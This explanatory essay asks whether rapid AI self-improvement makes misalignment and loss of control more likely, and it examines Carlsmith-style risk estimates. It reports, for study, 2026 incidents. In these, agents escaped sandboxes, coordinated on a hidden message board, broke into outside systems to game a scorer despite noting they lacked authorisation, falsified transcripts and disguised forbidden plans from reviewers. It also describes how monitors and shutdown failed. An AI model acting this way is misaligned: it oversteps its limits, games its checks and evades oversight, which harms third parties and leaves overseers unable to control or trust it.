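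Even if a self-improving system did come to act on the moral truth, people might not be safe. Objective morality might require creating as much pleasure as possible, and the system might then replace humans with beings that feel more pleasure for the same amount of matter. A system that dropped its developers' goals in favour of the moral truth would still be misaligned in the sense used here, though perhaps harmlessly.

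Müller and Cannon's objection has less force against R than against the argument they reconstruct. R requires AI systems that are very good at AI research, and such systems could be much worse at moral reflection. Any improvement in their goals might come only after people had lost control. But the orthogonality thesis doesn't show that R makes M more likely either. The thesis is only that great intelligence and bad goals can go together, which is no reason to expect a more capable system to have worse goals than a less capable one. A link between R and M has to come from something else, such as how developers train the systems.

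*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis on biological grounds. An organism learns what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence develops together with its values. Something similar may be true of trained AI systems. But the resulting values need not be the ones the developers wanted, and Soares uses evolution as an example of such a mismatch.

### Can alignment research keep pace?

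Rapid self-improvement would also provide a huge workforce for alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), researchers at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, tested how useful such a workforce might be by giving AI agents ten faults to reduce in small language models. The faults included deception, flattery, reward hacking and violations of privacy.

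Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The score was the method's improvement over the untrained model, as a share of the improvement needed for a perfect result. The agents could not use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the evaluation rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

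The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

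The agents' lead over the human researchers is probably smaller than these results suggest. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts at each fault, and the highest of so many noisy scores will tend to be too high. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human methods 20%, but that the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human one. The agents were much cheaper, at about $4 an hour against $150 for a human researcher. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

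A second experiment came closer to what rapid self-improvement would require. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable. Within about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is encouraging for the plan in which each generation aligns the next. But the two models were close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on one index, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

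Both experiments concerned faults that researchers already knew how to measure. For a new or rare fault, the agents would have no test to improve on. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Their monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in a few they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer.

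Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Some faults may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days, so each attempt to fix them takes much longer than 30 minutes. Bowkis and colleagues add that capability researchers can usually measure what they are trying to improve, while alignment researchers rely on indirect signs.

If AI speeds up only part of alignment research, the rest will limit the overall pace. Suppose the capability research and the alignment research for the next generation of AI systems would each take a year. AI then makes all of the capability research ten times as fast, but only half of the alignment research, because the other half depends on human judgement. The capability research now takes about five weeks and the alignment research about 29, so alignment falls behind even though it has become nearly twice as fast.

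### What decides the direction of the link?

In that example, the company can either build the next system after five weeks or wait until week 29. If it builds at once, R makes M more likely, because each generation starts with less of the alignment work done than it would under slower progress. If it waits, rapid self-improvement can happen only if alignment research is also fast, so R would be a sign that alignment was going well.

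Salib's argument has the same structure, except that an AI system makes the choice. In either case, rapid self-improvement is evidence against misaligned goals if whoever decides refuses to build a system they cannot align, and can tell whether they have aligned it. This evidence is reassuring only if people decide, because a misaligned AI that waited until it could align its successor would be ensuring that the successor shared its own goals.

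Even a company that waits for good test results might pass on to the next generation of models a fault that its tests missed. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal serious misalignment that it later discovered. Anthropic did find that one fault, biased reasoning, had become less common across its successive models, and it thinks changes in training were probably responsible. This suggests that more capable models need not be worse aligned.

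Rapid self-improvement probably makes misaligned goals more likely at present, because companies decide how much alignment work to do before each new generation of AI, under strong pressure not to fall behind their rivals, and the hardest parts of that work still depend on human judgement. Nobody has measured the size of the effect, and it could be small if the remaining faults are mostly of a kind that automated researchers can already reduce. A binding rule that made developers finish the alignment work before each new generation could reverse the effect, so that rapid self-improvement made misaligned goals less likely, provided that someone could tell when the work was finished.

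## What do the incidents of 2026 show about monitoring and shutdown?

The strength of the link between R and F depends on how much more often monitoring and shutdown would fail with rapid self-improvement than without it. Nobody can yet observe monitoring and shutdown under rapid self-improvement, but breaches in 2026 give some evidence of how they fail without it. AI agents got into other organisations' computers several times that year, when no developer had confirmed self-improvement at anything like the speed R requires. The table covers three of these breaches and a fourth incident, in which a model got out of a restricted training environment.

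| Incident | Began | Developer noticed | Outsiders learned | What the developer stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models breach three organisations | April | 23–24 July | Organisations from 27 July, public on 30 July | All cybersecurity tests, 23 July |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Agency on 10 September, public on 24 September | No stop reported |
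| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 8 July (attack 11–13 July) | Alert on 19 July, link to the attack found on 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, public on 21 July | The test on 20 July, the models by 29 July, some other training for two weeks |
| OpenAI model in training contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within 18 minutes | Around 25 September | The run after almost three hours, then training of the most capable models until 1 October |

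### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test of hacking skill. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran its models without their usual safeguards to find the limits of their abilities. It kept each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and intended each to work alone and offline. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these rarely gave up. They looked for ways to cheat, began leaving one another messages in an internal software service, and found a way onto the internet.

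In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' behaviour for Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some wrote in their reasoning that they were probably not authorised to do this, but carried on.

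OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know about the board or understand its importance. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test and its message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After the agents' activity crashed the shared service on 4 July, the security team took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

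These incidents were different kinds of failure. In May the information did not reach the people who could have acted on it, which is a monitoring failure (F1). In June the responders had much of the information and decided to let the run continue, which is a shutdown failure (F2). In July they intervened by closing particular routes, but they kept the model in use, and it was good at finding new ones.

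Hugging Face, not OpenAI, ended the attack. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach, and announced the breach three days later. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack only because agents had also broken into its internal systems, which set off an alert on 19 July. Shutting down the models then took more than a week. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had stopped all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but it found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July.

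OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on this test. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That result probably overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the incident.

The early failure to notice probably also contributed to the models' misaligned behaviour. The model behind most of the attack had trained while agents were using the first message board. OpenAI's later review found that cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had increased during one of the model's training runs, and that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. The forecaster in the first worked example treated M and F as independent once she knew whether R was true. If monitoring failures during training make misaligned goals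 more likely, M and F would occur together more often than she calculated, even without rapid self-improvement.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents the government released to parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company told Asianet Newsable that it began the review partly because of the Hugging Face attack (*OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*). Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence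 that the agent saw patient records.

OpenAI first contacted Services Australia 83 days after the breach and 29 days after its own security team had recorded it. Better monitoring would not have shortened those last 29 days. OpenAI sent the message to an email address meant for tips from the public, and the agency's staff found it a day and a half later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Albanese complained to OpenAI about the late notice and said that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

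### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which led to a breach of a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. The models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

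The review found all three incidents within two days, although the earliest had happened at least 12 weeks before. The evidence was in records that nobody had examined closely enough. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either. A public software registry's security systems did remove a harmful package that one model had uploaded, but this took about an hour, and by then the package had run on 15 real systems.

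Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack, and Claude Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped its attack on its own, while no person was watching. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three cases.

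### The September training incident

Monitoring worked much better on 20 September, when a research model got around network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's incident report, says that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

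In August, OpenAI had told responders to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that one of its most severe alerts was false. If the September alert was in that category, they missed the deadline by about two hours. The delay came entirely from the company's own equipment and staff, since the model was not resisting shutdown.

### What the developers changed

Both companies stopped some of their work. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests. It also halted training for a time, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It also began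 requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in such training or in tests.

These upgrades did not prevent the September incident (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI then suspended training and testing of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools. The company promised to resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

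Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The same article describes Control Room, a shutdown system that OpenAI presented in November. The software that runs a model needs permission from Control Room to continue each job, and a monitor can have that permission withdrawn, which stops the job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, all requests to the models covered by this rule are blocked until it works again. The 35 seconds do not include the time the monitor needs to find the problem, according to CNews' *Создан «стоп-кран» для ChatGPT на случай его выхода из-под контроля* (2026).

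California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over unsafe testing, citing at least 80 incidents, most of them previously unknown to the public, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says that every large developer faces such risks. Under the outside assessments OpenAI agreed to in November, Apollo Research may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security or intellectual property. Inc. Russia also mentions reports of a delay to a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI has not confirmed any connection with the incidents.

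### Two readings of the incidents

On a pessimistic reading, monitoring already fails even without rapid self-improvement. The developers took weeks or months to discover three of the four incidents, and outsiders did little better. A takeover attempt that needed six weeks would have finished before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach, even if AI had not improved at all in the meantime. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments. If this reading is right, F depends less on R than the argument implies.

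F was false in all four cases, because people regained control well before any point of no return. Warning signs came before any catastrophe, much as Korman predicts. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find its own incidents within days. OpenAI's detection time fell from weeks to minutes between July and September, and both companies gave up valuable work to make repairs. These facts support the optimistic view that developers will correct their mistakes while progress is gradual.

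The forecaster in the first worked example gave F a probability of 0.7 with R and 0.1 without it. To see how each reading affects the argument, suppose the pessimistic one raises the 0.1 to 0.4, the optimistic one lowers it to 0.05, and all her other figures stay the same.

| | Before the incidents | Pessimistic reading | Optimistic reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| F if R is false | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
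| F if R is true | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| How many times likelier F is with R | 7 | 1.75 | 14 |
| R, M and F together | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| M and F without R | 0.024 | 0.096 | 0.012 |
| M and F, with or without R | 0.108 | 0.18 | 0.096 |

On the pessimistic reading, misaligned systems could escape control without rapid self-improvement, which raises the total risk but makes F less dependent on R. The optimistic reading has the opposite effects. A critic who says the incidents prove that gradual correction works is therefore conceding that it matters a great deal whether progress stays gradual. Neither reading changes the probability of the full scenario unless it also changes the probability of F given R.

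If alerts go unanswered because a company is careless, they would probably go unanswered during rapid self-improvement too, and 0.7 may be too low. If monitors and automatic shutdowns keep improving, some of that improvement would carry over to rapid self-improvement, and 0.7 may be too high. But OpenAI announced Control Room about four months after discovering the Hugging Face attack. During rapid self-improvement, safeguards that took that long would have to work on far more capable models than the ones that prompted them. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators similarly calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

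The September incident is probably the best guide to what OpenAI could do by late 2026, since its monitors were running. The company noticed the incident almost at once, which supports the optimistic reading on F1. But its automatic shutdown did not work, and the company discovered this only when it needed the shutdown, which supports the pessimistic reading on F2.

### Why a few incidents cannot measure the link

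Measuring the link between rapid self-improvement and failures of monitoring and shutdown would require failure rates both with and without rapid self-improvement. The 2026 incidents all come from the period without it, and even that is uncertain, because AI systems were already doing a large share of the programming at AI companies that year. The incidents may therefore reflect partial acceleration and be weak evidence about failure rates when AI development moves at ordinary speed.

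Four cases would be too few even if each were an independent test of whether developers can regain control in time. The chance of four successes is 81% if the probability of F is 0.05, 66% if it is 0.1 and 13% if it is 0.4. Four successes would therefore be evidence against 0.4 but would hardly help to distinguish 0.05 from 0.1. The actual incidents are weak evidence even against 0.4, because no system in them was trying to take over and a much less competent company would probably have recovered from them too.

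The four discoveries were not independent either. The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic's review and helped prompt the review that uncovered the Medicare breach. If OpenAI had missed the alert on 19 July, three of the four incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer. The list also leaves out any incidents that nobody has found. CNews reports that OpenAI's agents took over a German website for programmers in the spring and turned it into their own forum, and that the takeover became public only in September.

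The models in the first three incidents lacked many of the safeguards that developers give to released models. OpenAI found that using the instructions and software of its public products could make its models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the hacking test. Detection delays in tests without these safeguards may therefore exaggerate the danger from systems in ordinary use. They are better evidence about research models inside companies, which are also the systems that would carry out rapid self-improvement.

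The agents also made little effort to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. In the cases they saw, the agents said they were trying to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the records that its graders and monitors use. A system that wanted to deceive its developers would have reason to attack those records, so how quickly developers noticed these agents may not show how quickly they would notice one that was hiding.

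Companies could collect better evidence by staging incidents. They could plant realistic warning signs at random times, record how long staff took to notice them and stop the run, and repeat the exercise as AI took over more of the research. If the delays stayed the same while capability doubled faster and faster, developers could directly measure how much less time they had to respond. They would still not learn from staged incidents how well a system could hide if it had a reason to.

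## Do step-by-step risk estimates miss the links between assumptions?

Nobody has measured how strongly the assumptions depend on one another, so forecasters have to use judgement. They usually break a catastrophe into steps and apply the chain rule, multiplying the probabilities of each step given the earlier ones. The arithmetic is correct, but the answer can still be badly wrong if forecasters judge these conditional probabilities poorly.

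### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used this method to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

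| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
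| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, apparently without publishing new figures for the separate premises.

He did allow for links between the premises. For example, he says that premise 4 becomes much more probable if premises 2 and 3 are true, because people are then probably building systems that would misbehave but are tempting to use. His figures also imply a link between incentives and premise 3. He gives premise 3 a probability of 40% if there are strong incentives, but 35% in an appendix with a shorter version of the argument that leaves out the premise about incentives. Since he gives strong incentives a probability of 80%, premise 3 would have a probability of only 15% without them (0.8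 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%).

Carlsmith warns that the numbers are rough. His low and high guesses for every premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He also tried drawing each probability at random from a range, which gave a narrower spread, but he notes that this fails to capture some correlations. When the draws are random, high values for some premises tend to cancel out low values for others, but a forecaster who is too optimistic about one premise may be too optimistic about the rest, and then the errors add up.

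### Where speed enters

None of the six premises mentions rapid self-improvement (R). Carlsmith thinks that fast progress, sudden jumps and intelligence explosions could make an important difference, but he assumes none of them because he thinks serious risks can arise without them.

Speed still affects how likely premises 4 and 5 are. Carlsmith says that very rapid progress would leave less time to learn from warning signs, give a small lead a larger advantage, and cause upheaval in society. On premise 5, he says that $1 trillion of damage need not lead to a complete loss of human power, especially if progress is slower.

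His figures for premises 4 and 5 therefore have to average over fast and slow futures, and such averages are easy to get wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives R a probability of 25%, given the first three premises. She thinks only speed links premises 4 and 5, and her average for each is the same as Carlsmith's.

| | If R is true | If R is false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this case | 0.25 | 0.75 | |
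| Premise 4 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Premise 5, if premise 4 is true | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.305 |

If she multiplies her average probabilities for premises 4 and 5, she gets 26%, but the correct figure is 30.5%. If premise 4 is true, R has a probability of 37%, so she should give premise 5 a probability of 47%, not 40%. Her estimate for the whole argument then rises from 5.1% to 6.0%.

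In this example, forgetting about speed changes the final number only a little, but it greatly affects what she should think if she later learns whether R is true. Given the first three premises, the probability of a catastrophe is 77% if R is true and 13% if it is false. The 6% figure alone doesn't show how much the risk depends on R.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky argues that people who split an event into many stages and multiply their probabilities often get a result that is far too low, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 forecast for Donald Trump, who went on to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six "stages of doom" that Trump would have to survive, and NECSI's *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* explains that Silver gave Trump a 1 in 2 chance at each stage, or less than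 2% overall.

One surprising result doesn't prove a forecast wrong, because events with a probability of 2% do sometimes happen. Yudkowsky's objection is to the method, and he describes three errors in a passage that Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*:

- People fail to use conditional probabilities. Even those who try to do so find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier stages had really happened.
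- They overlook other routes to the same outcome, so that some of the stages are not necessary.
- They prefer middling probabilities to extreme ones, so adding stages can push the result as low as they like. A sceptic who wants a low number will be tempted to add more.

The first error can be large. Suppose there was an 80% chance that Trump was a weak candidate, with a 40% chance of surviving each stage, and a 20% chance that he was a strong one, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage. Judged in advance, his chance of surviving any single stage is then 50%. But his chance of surviving all six is 11%, about seven times Silver's figure. If he had already survived five stages, he would almost certainly be a strong candidate, and his chance of surviving the sixth would be 87%.

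NECSI says that Silver's assumption of independence is also mathematically inconsistent. For example, if 17 candidates each had to win six such coin tosses, their chances of winning the nomination would add up to only 27%, even though one of them would have to win it.

The preference for middling numbers distorts the overall estimate even if the stages are independent. Ten stages with a probability of 99% each have a combined probability of about 90%. If a cautious forecaster gives each stage 90% because 99% seems overconfident, the combined probability falls to about 35%.

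### What defenders of the method say

Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's post about cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that future technology will revive them. Kaufman replies that he did use conditional probabilities, and that he left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. He wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if his probability estimate had been high enough. He accepts that it is hard to imagine learning that several earlier stages have succeeded, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

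Kaufman also defends the method in general. Businesses routinely estimate what share of visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can measure those rates and correct its mistakes, while people estimating the risk of AI takeover have no large set of past attempts to measure.

Carlsmith, however, argues in a comment on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that not breaking a claim into premises can hide how many conditions it depends on. Someone who asks only "Will AI take over?" may picture one vivid story and forget that it has six parts. In the report, Carlsmith adds that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. His shorter version has three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and still comes to about 5%. This is some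 evidence that his answer did not depend on the number of premises, though he admits that he had become used to thinking in terms of six.

Step-by-step estimates can miss other routes to takeover, and Carlsmith accepts that his 5% is a lower bound for this reason. He says he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios in which AI systems seek power but one of the premises is false.

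### Listing too many routes

Pessimists can make the opposite mistake. Suppose someone lists ten ways AI could cause a catastrophe and gives each a probability of 5%, because a smaller number would seem complacent. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one is 40%. If the right figure for each was 0.5%, the total chance should have been about 5%. People rarely write this calculation down. More often they say there are many ways for things to go wrong and leave the listener to imagine a large total.

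The same thing can happen if someone treats survival as requiring many successes, as Soares does. Multiplying ten 80% probabilities gives humanity about an 11% chance of survival. That estimate may be right, but someone who habitually chose middling probabilities would get the same result.

Positive dependence makes it more likely that several conditions will all hold, but less likely that at least one of several routes will occur. If the ten routes, each with a probability of 5%, always occurred together, the chance of a catastrophe would be 5%, not 40%. Anyone who argues that failures tend to happen together should therefore not treat the routes to disaster as independent.

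### Do the reviewers' answers move together?

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked outside experts to review his report. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists 12 reviews, most of which include a probability for each premise. The foundation later paid for reviews by 21 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. The table compares some of these estimates. Each probability is conditional on the premises above it, and the superforecasters' figures are medians from May 2023.

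| | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 77% | 65% | 65% | 30% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment harder | 75% | 75% | 40% | 15% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 4. Serious damage | 90% | 90% | 65% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Loss of power | 95% | 80% | 40% | 30% | 0.5% | 5% |
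| 6. Catastrophe | 98% | 95% | 95% | 75% | 98% | 40% |
| Product | 44% | 30% | 5% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| Overall answer | 65% | 30% | 5% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Reviewers who gave a high probability to one premise tended to give high probabilities to others. Their answers were positively correlated for 13 of the 15 pairs formed by the six premises. If the 15 correlations were independent and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of at least 13 being positive would be about 0.4%.

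The analyst who calculated this advised readers to put almost no trust in it. The 15 correlations all come from the same six sets of answers, so they are not independent. Even if the result would be unlikely without a real pattern, that doesn't tell us how likely the pattern is. The analyst also admitted that he might not have mentioned the result if it had gone against him. And he had to invent some of the data by dividing Soares's figures equally among premises that Soares had combined.

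More basically, the correlations show that some reviewers are more pessimistic than others about several premises, not that the premises are linked in the world. But they do matter when combining the reviewers' opinions. Nine reviewers answered all six questions. Averaging their answers to each question and multiplying the averages gives about 6%. Multiplying each reviewer's own answers first and then averaging the nine results gives about 11%. The second method keeps each reviewer's answers together, so a consistent pessimist's high estimates are multiplied with each other before being averaged with anyone else's.

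Kokotajlo and Lifland account for most of that difference. Without them, the two methods still differ, giving 2.8% and 3.9%, but seven people are too few to say much about the size of the effect.

### Do people give a higher number when asked directly?

If the multiple-stage fallacy is common, people should often give the whole event a higher probability than the product of their answers about each step. Kokotajlo did, estimating 65% overall when his answers multiply to 44%, and he said he was worried about the fallacy. The other eight reviewers who answered every question gave overall estimates that match their products almost exactly, as we would expect if they had multiplied. We therefore can't tell from their figures whether they would have given different estimates without the steps.

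The superforecasters' estimates seem to provide clearer evidence. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith reports that their median probability for the whole argument was 1%, but multiplying their medians for the separate premises gives only about 0.2%.

A gap like this can arise even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two steps. One says 20% and 90%, another says 90% and 20%, and the third says 20% for both. Multiplying each person's estimates gives 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median product is 18%. But the median estimate for each step is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. The superforecasters' fivefold gap may have the same explanation. To test for the fallacy, researchers would have to compare each person's product with a direct estimate that person made before seeing the steps.

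### Why people may condition too little

One plausible reason forecasters find it hard to condition properly is that the same general belief often lies behind several of their answers, as with Hanson's estimates. If someone who thinks technology usually advances in small steps is asked to suppose that R is true, they may change the speed of progress in the future they imagine but keep that belief, even though R would be evidence against it.

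The other reason is that when a prediction fails, whoever predicted the opposite turns out to be right. If you lose three bets on unrelated football matches to the same colleague, you should be wary of a fourth, even if you still can't see what the colleague knows that you don't. A sceptic who turned out to be wrong about R should likewise give more weight to the people who had expected it, including their views on M and F. This is hard to do when the sceptic is only imagining being wrong, because those people's reasons still seem unconvincing.

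How much the sceptic should change their mind depends on who predicted R correctly. Some people expect rapid self-improvement to go well. If Salib is right that AI systems would be reluctant to improve themselves, R could even be a sign that alignment was easy. R would discredit a forecaster who had ruled it out, but it wouldn't prove that the most pessimistic forecaster who predicted it was right about everything else.

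### How an essay reached 1.6%

Uncertainty about the separate steps can also seem to lower the risk. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates, a health economist, asked 42 people interested in AI risk about six steps, adapted from Carlsmith's, that lead from the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a catastrophe caused by an AGI that nobody controls. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%, but Bates's best estimate is 1.6%.

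He took his method from a paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations if there should be many of them. For each of the six steps, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplied the six answers together, and repeated the process 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or higher. The results are lopsided because a single very low answer makes the product low, even if all the others are 100%.

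The 1.6% is the geometric mean of these results, which is much more sensitive to low numbers than an ordinary average. For example, the geometric mean of 1% and 81% is 9%, while their ordinary average is 41%. If you think two theories are equally likely to be right, and one implies a 1% risk of catastrophe and the other 81%, your overall probability of catastrophe should be 41%. Likewise, if each of the 5,000 results is equally likely to be the true risk, the overall probability is their ordinary average. That average should be close to the 18.7% that Bates started with, because the computer picked the answers independently.

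Bates accepts that people could argue about whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds, but he would rather readers focused on the spread. He takes it to mean that we probably live in a world where the risk is low but might live in one where it is very high. This is a useful way to think about R, because the forecaster's 6% in the example with Carlsmith's premises also combined a smaller risk if R is false with a much larger one if it is true.

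Bates himself points out another weakness. The method picks the answer to each question separately, so it can combine an optimist's answer to one question with a pessimist's answer to the next. Suppose there are two questions and two respondents, an optimist who answers 10% to both and a pessimist who answers 90% to both.

| | Possible results | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
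| Each person's answers kept together | 1%, 81% | 41% | 9% |
| Answers mixed at random | 1%, 9%, 9%, 81% | 25% | 9% |

Mixing the answers makes the extreme results less common and lowers the ordinary average from 41% to 25%. Bates calls his method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and says that correcting it would need a better statistician. In this example, the geometric mean is 9% with or without mixing. His headline figure might therefore stay the same after a correction, but only because links between the answers don't affect a geometric mean.

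His survey also asked people directly for the probability of a catastrophe. The average was 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the average estimates for each step. Among the 14 respondents who considered themselves at least partly expert, it was 39.1%, compared with 29.6%. Both direct estimates were higher, as Yudkowsky would predict. Part of each gap could come from multiplying averages, which doesn't keep each person's answers together, just as the random sampling doesn't.

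### Putting the links into the model

A forecaster can record the links between assumptions by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each claim to the claims it affects, then giving each claim a probability for every combination of truth values of the claims that point to it. The forecaster in the first worked example did this on a small scale, with arrows from R to M and from R to F.

Engineers often use a fault tree instead. They start with the disaster and work backwards, asking at each point whether several events must all happen or whether any one of them is enough. This makes it harder to forget other routes to the disaster. But a fault tree misses common-cause failures unless someone draws the shared cause. If monitoring and shutdown were on separate branches, the tree would need to show R feeding into both.

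Such models need more numbers. Six claims that can each be true or false have 64 possible combinations, and describing all of them takes 63 probabilities. Carlsmith needs only six because he considers only the combination in which every premise is true. Adding R as a seventh claim would double the number of combinations to 128. A diagram keeps the number of probabilities manageable if most of the possible arrows are missing. If no claim depends directly on more than two others, seven claims need at most 28 probabilities.

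Few people have attempted this for AI takeover. Bates searched two online forums where people often discuss AI risk. The only models he found that gave a probability for every step were Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it. He expected a larger effort, the MTAIR project, to produce much better numbers than his own.

A diagram can't supply the missing evidence. Someone still has to estimate how likely F is if R is true and if R is false, and those estimates may be guesses. But the guesses are then visible, so a critic can change one and see how the result changes. In Carlsmith's chain, the effect of speed is included in the 65% and the 40%, so a reader who disagrees about it has no separate number to change.

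### Do people's beliefs form clusters?

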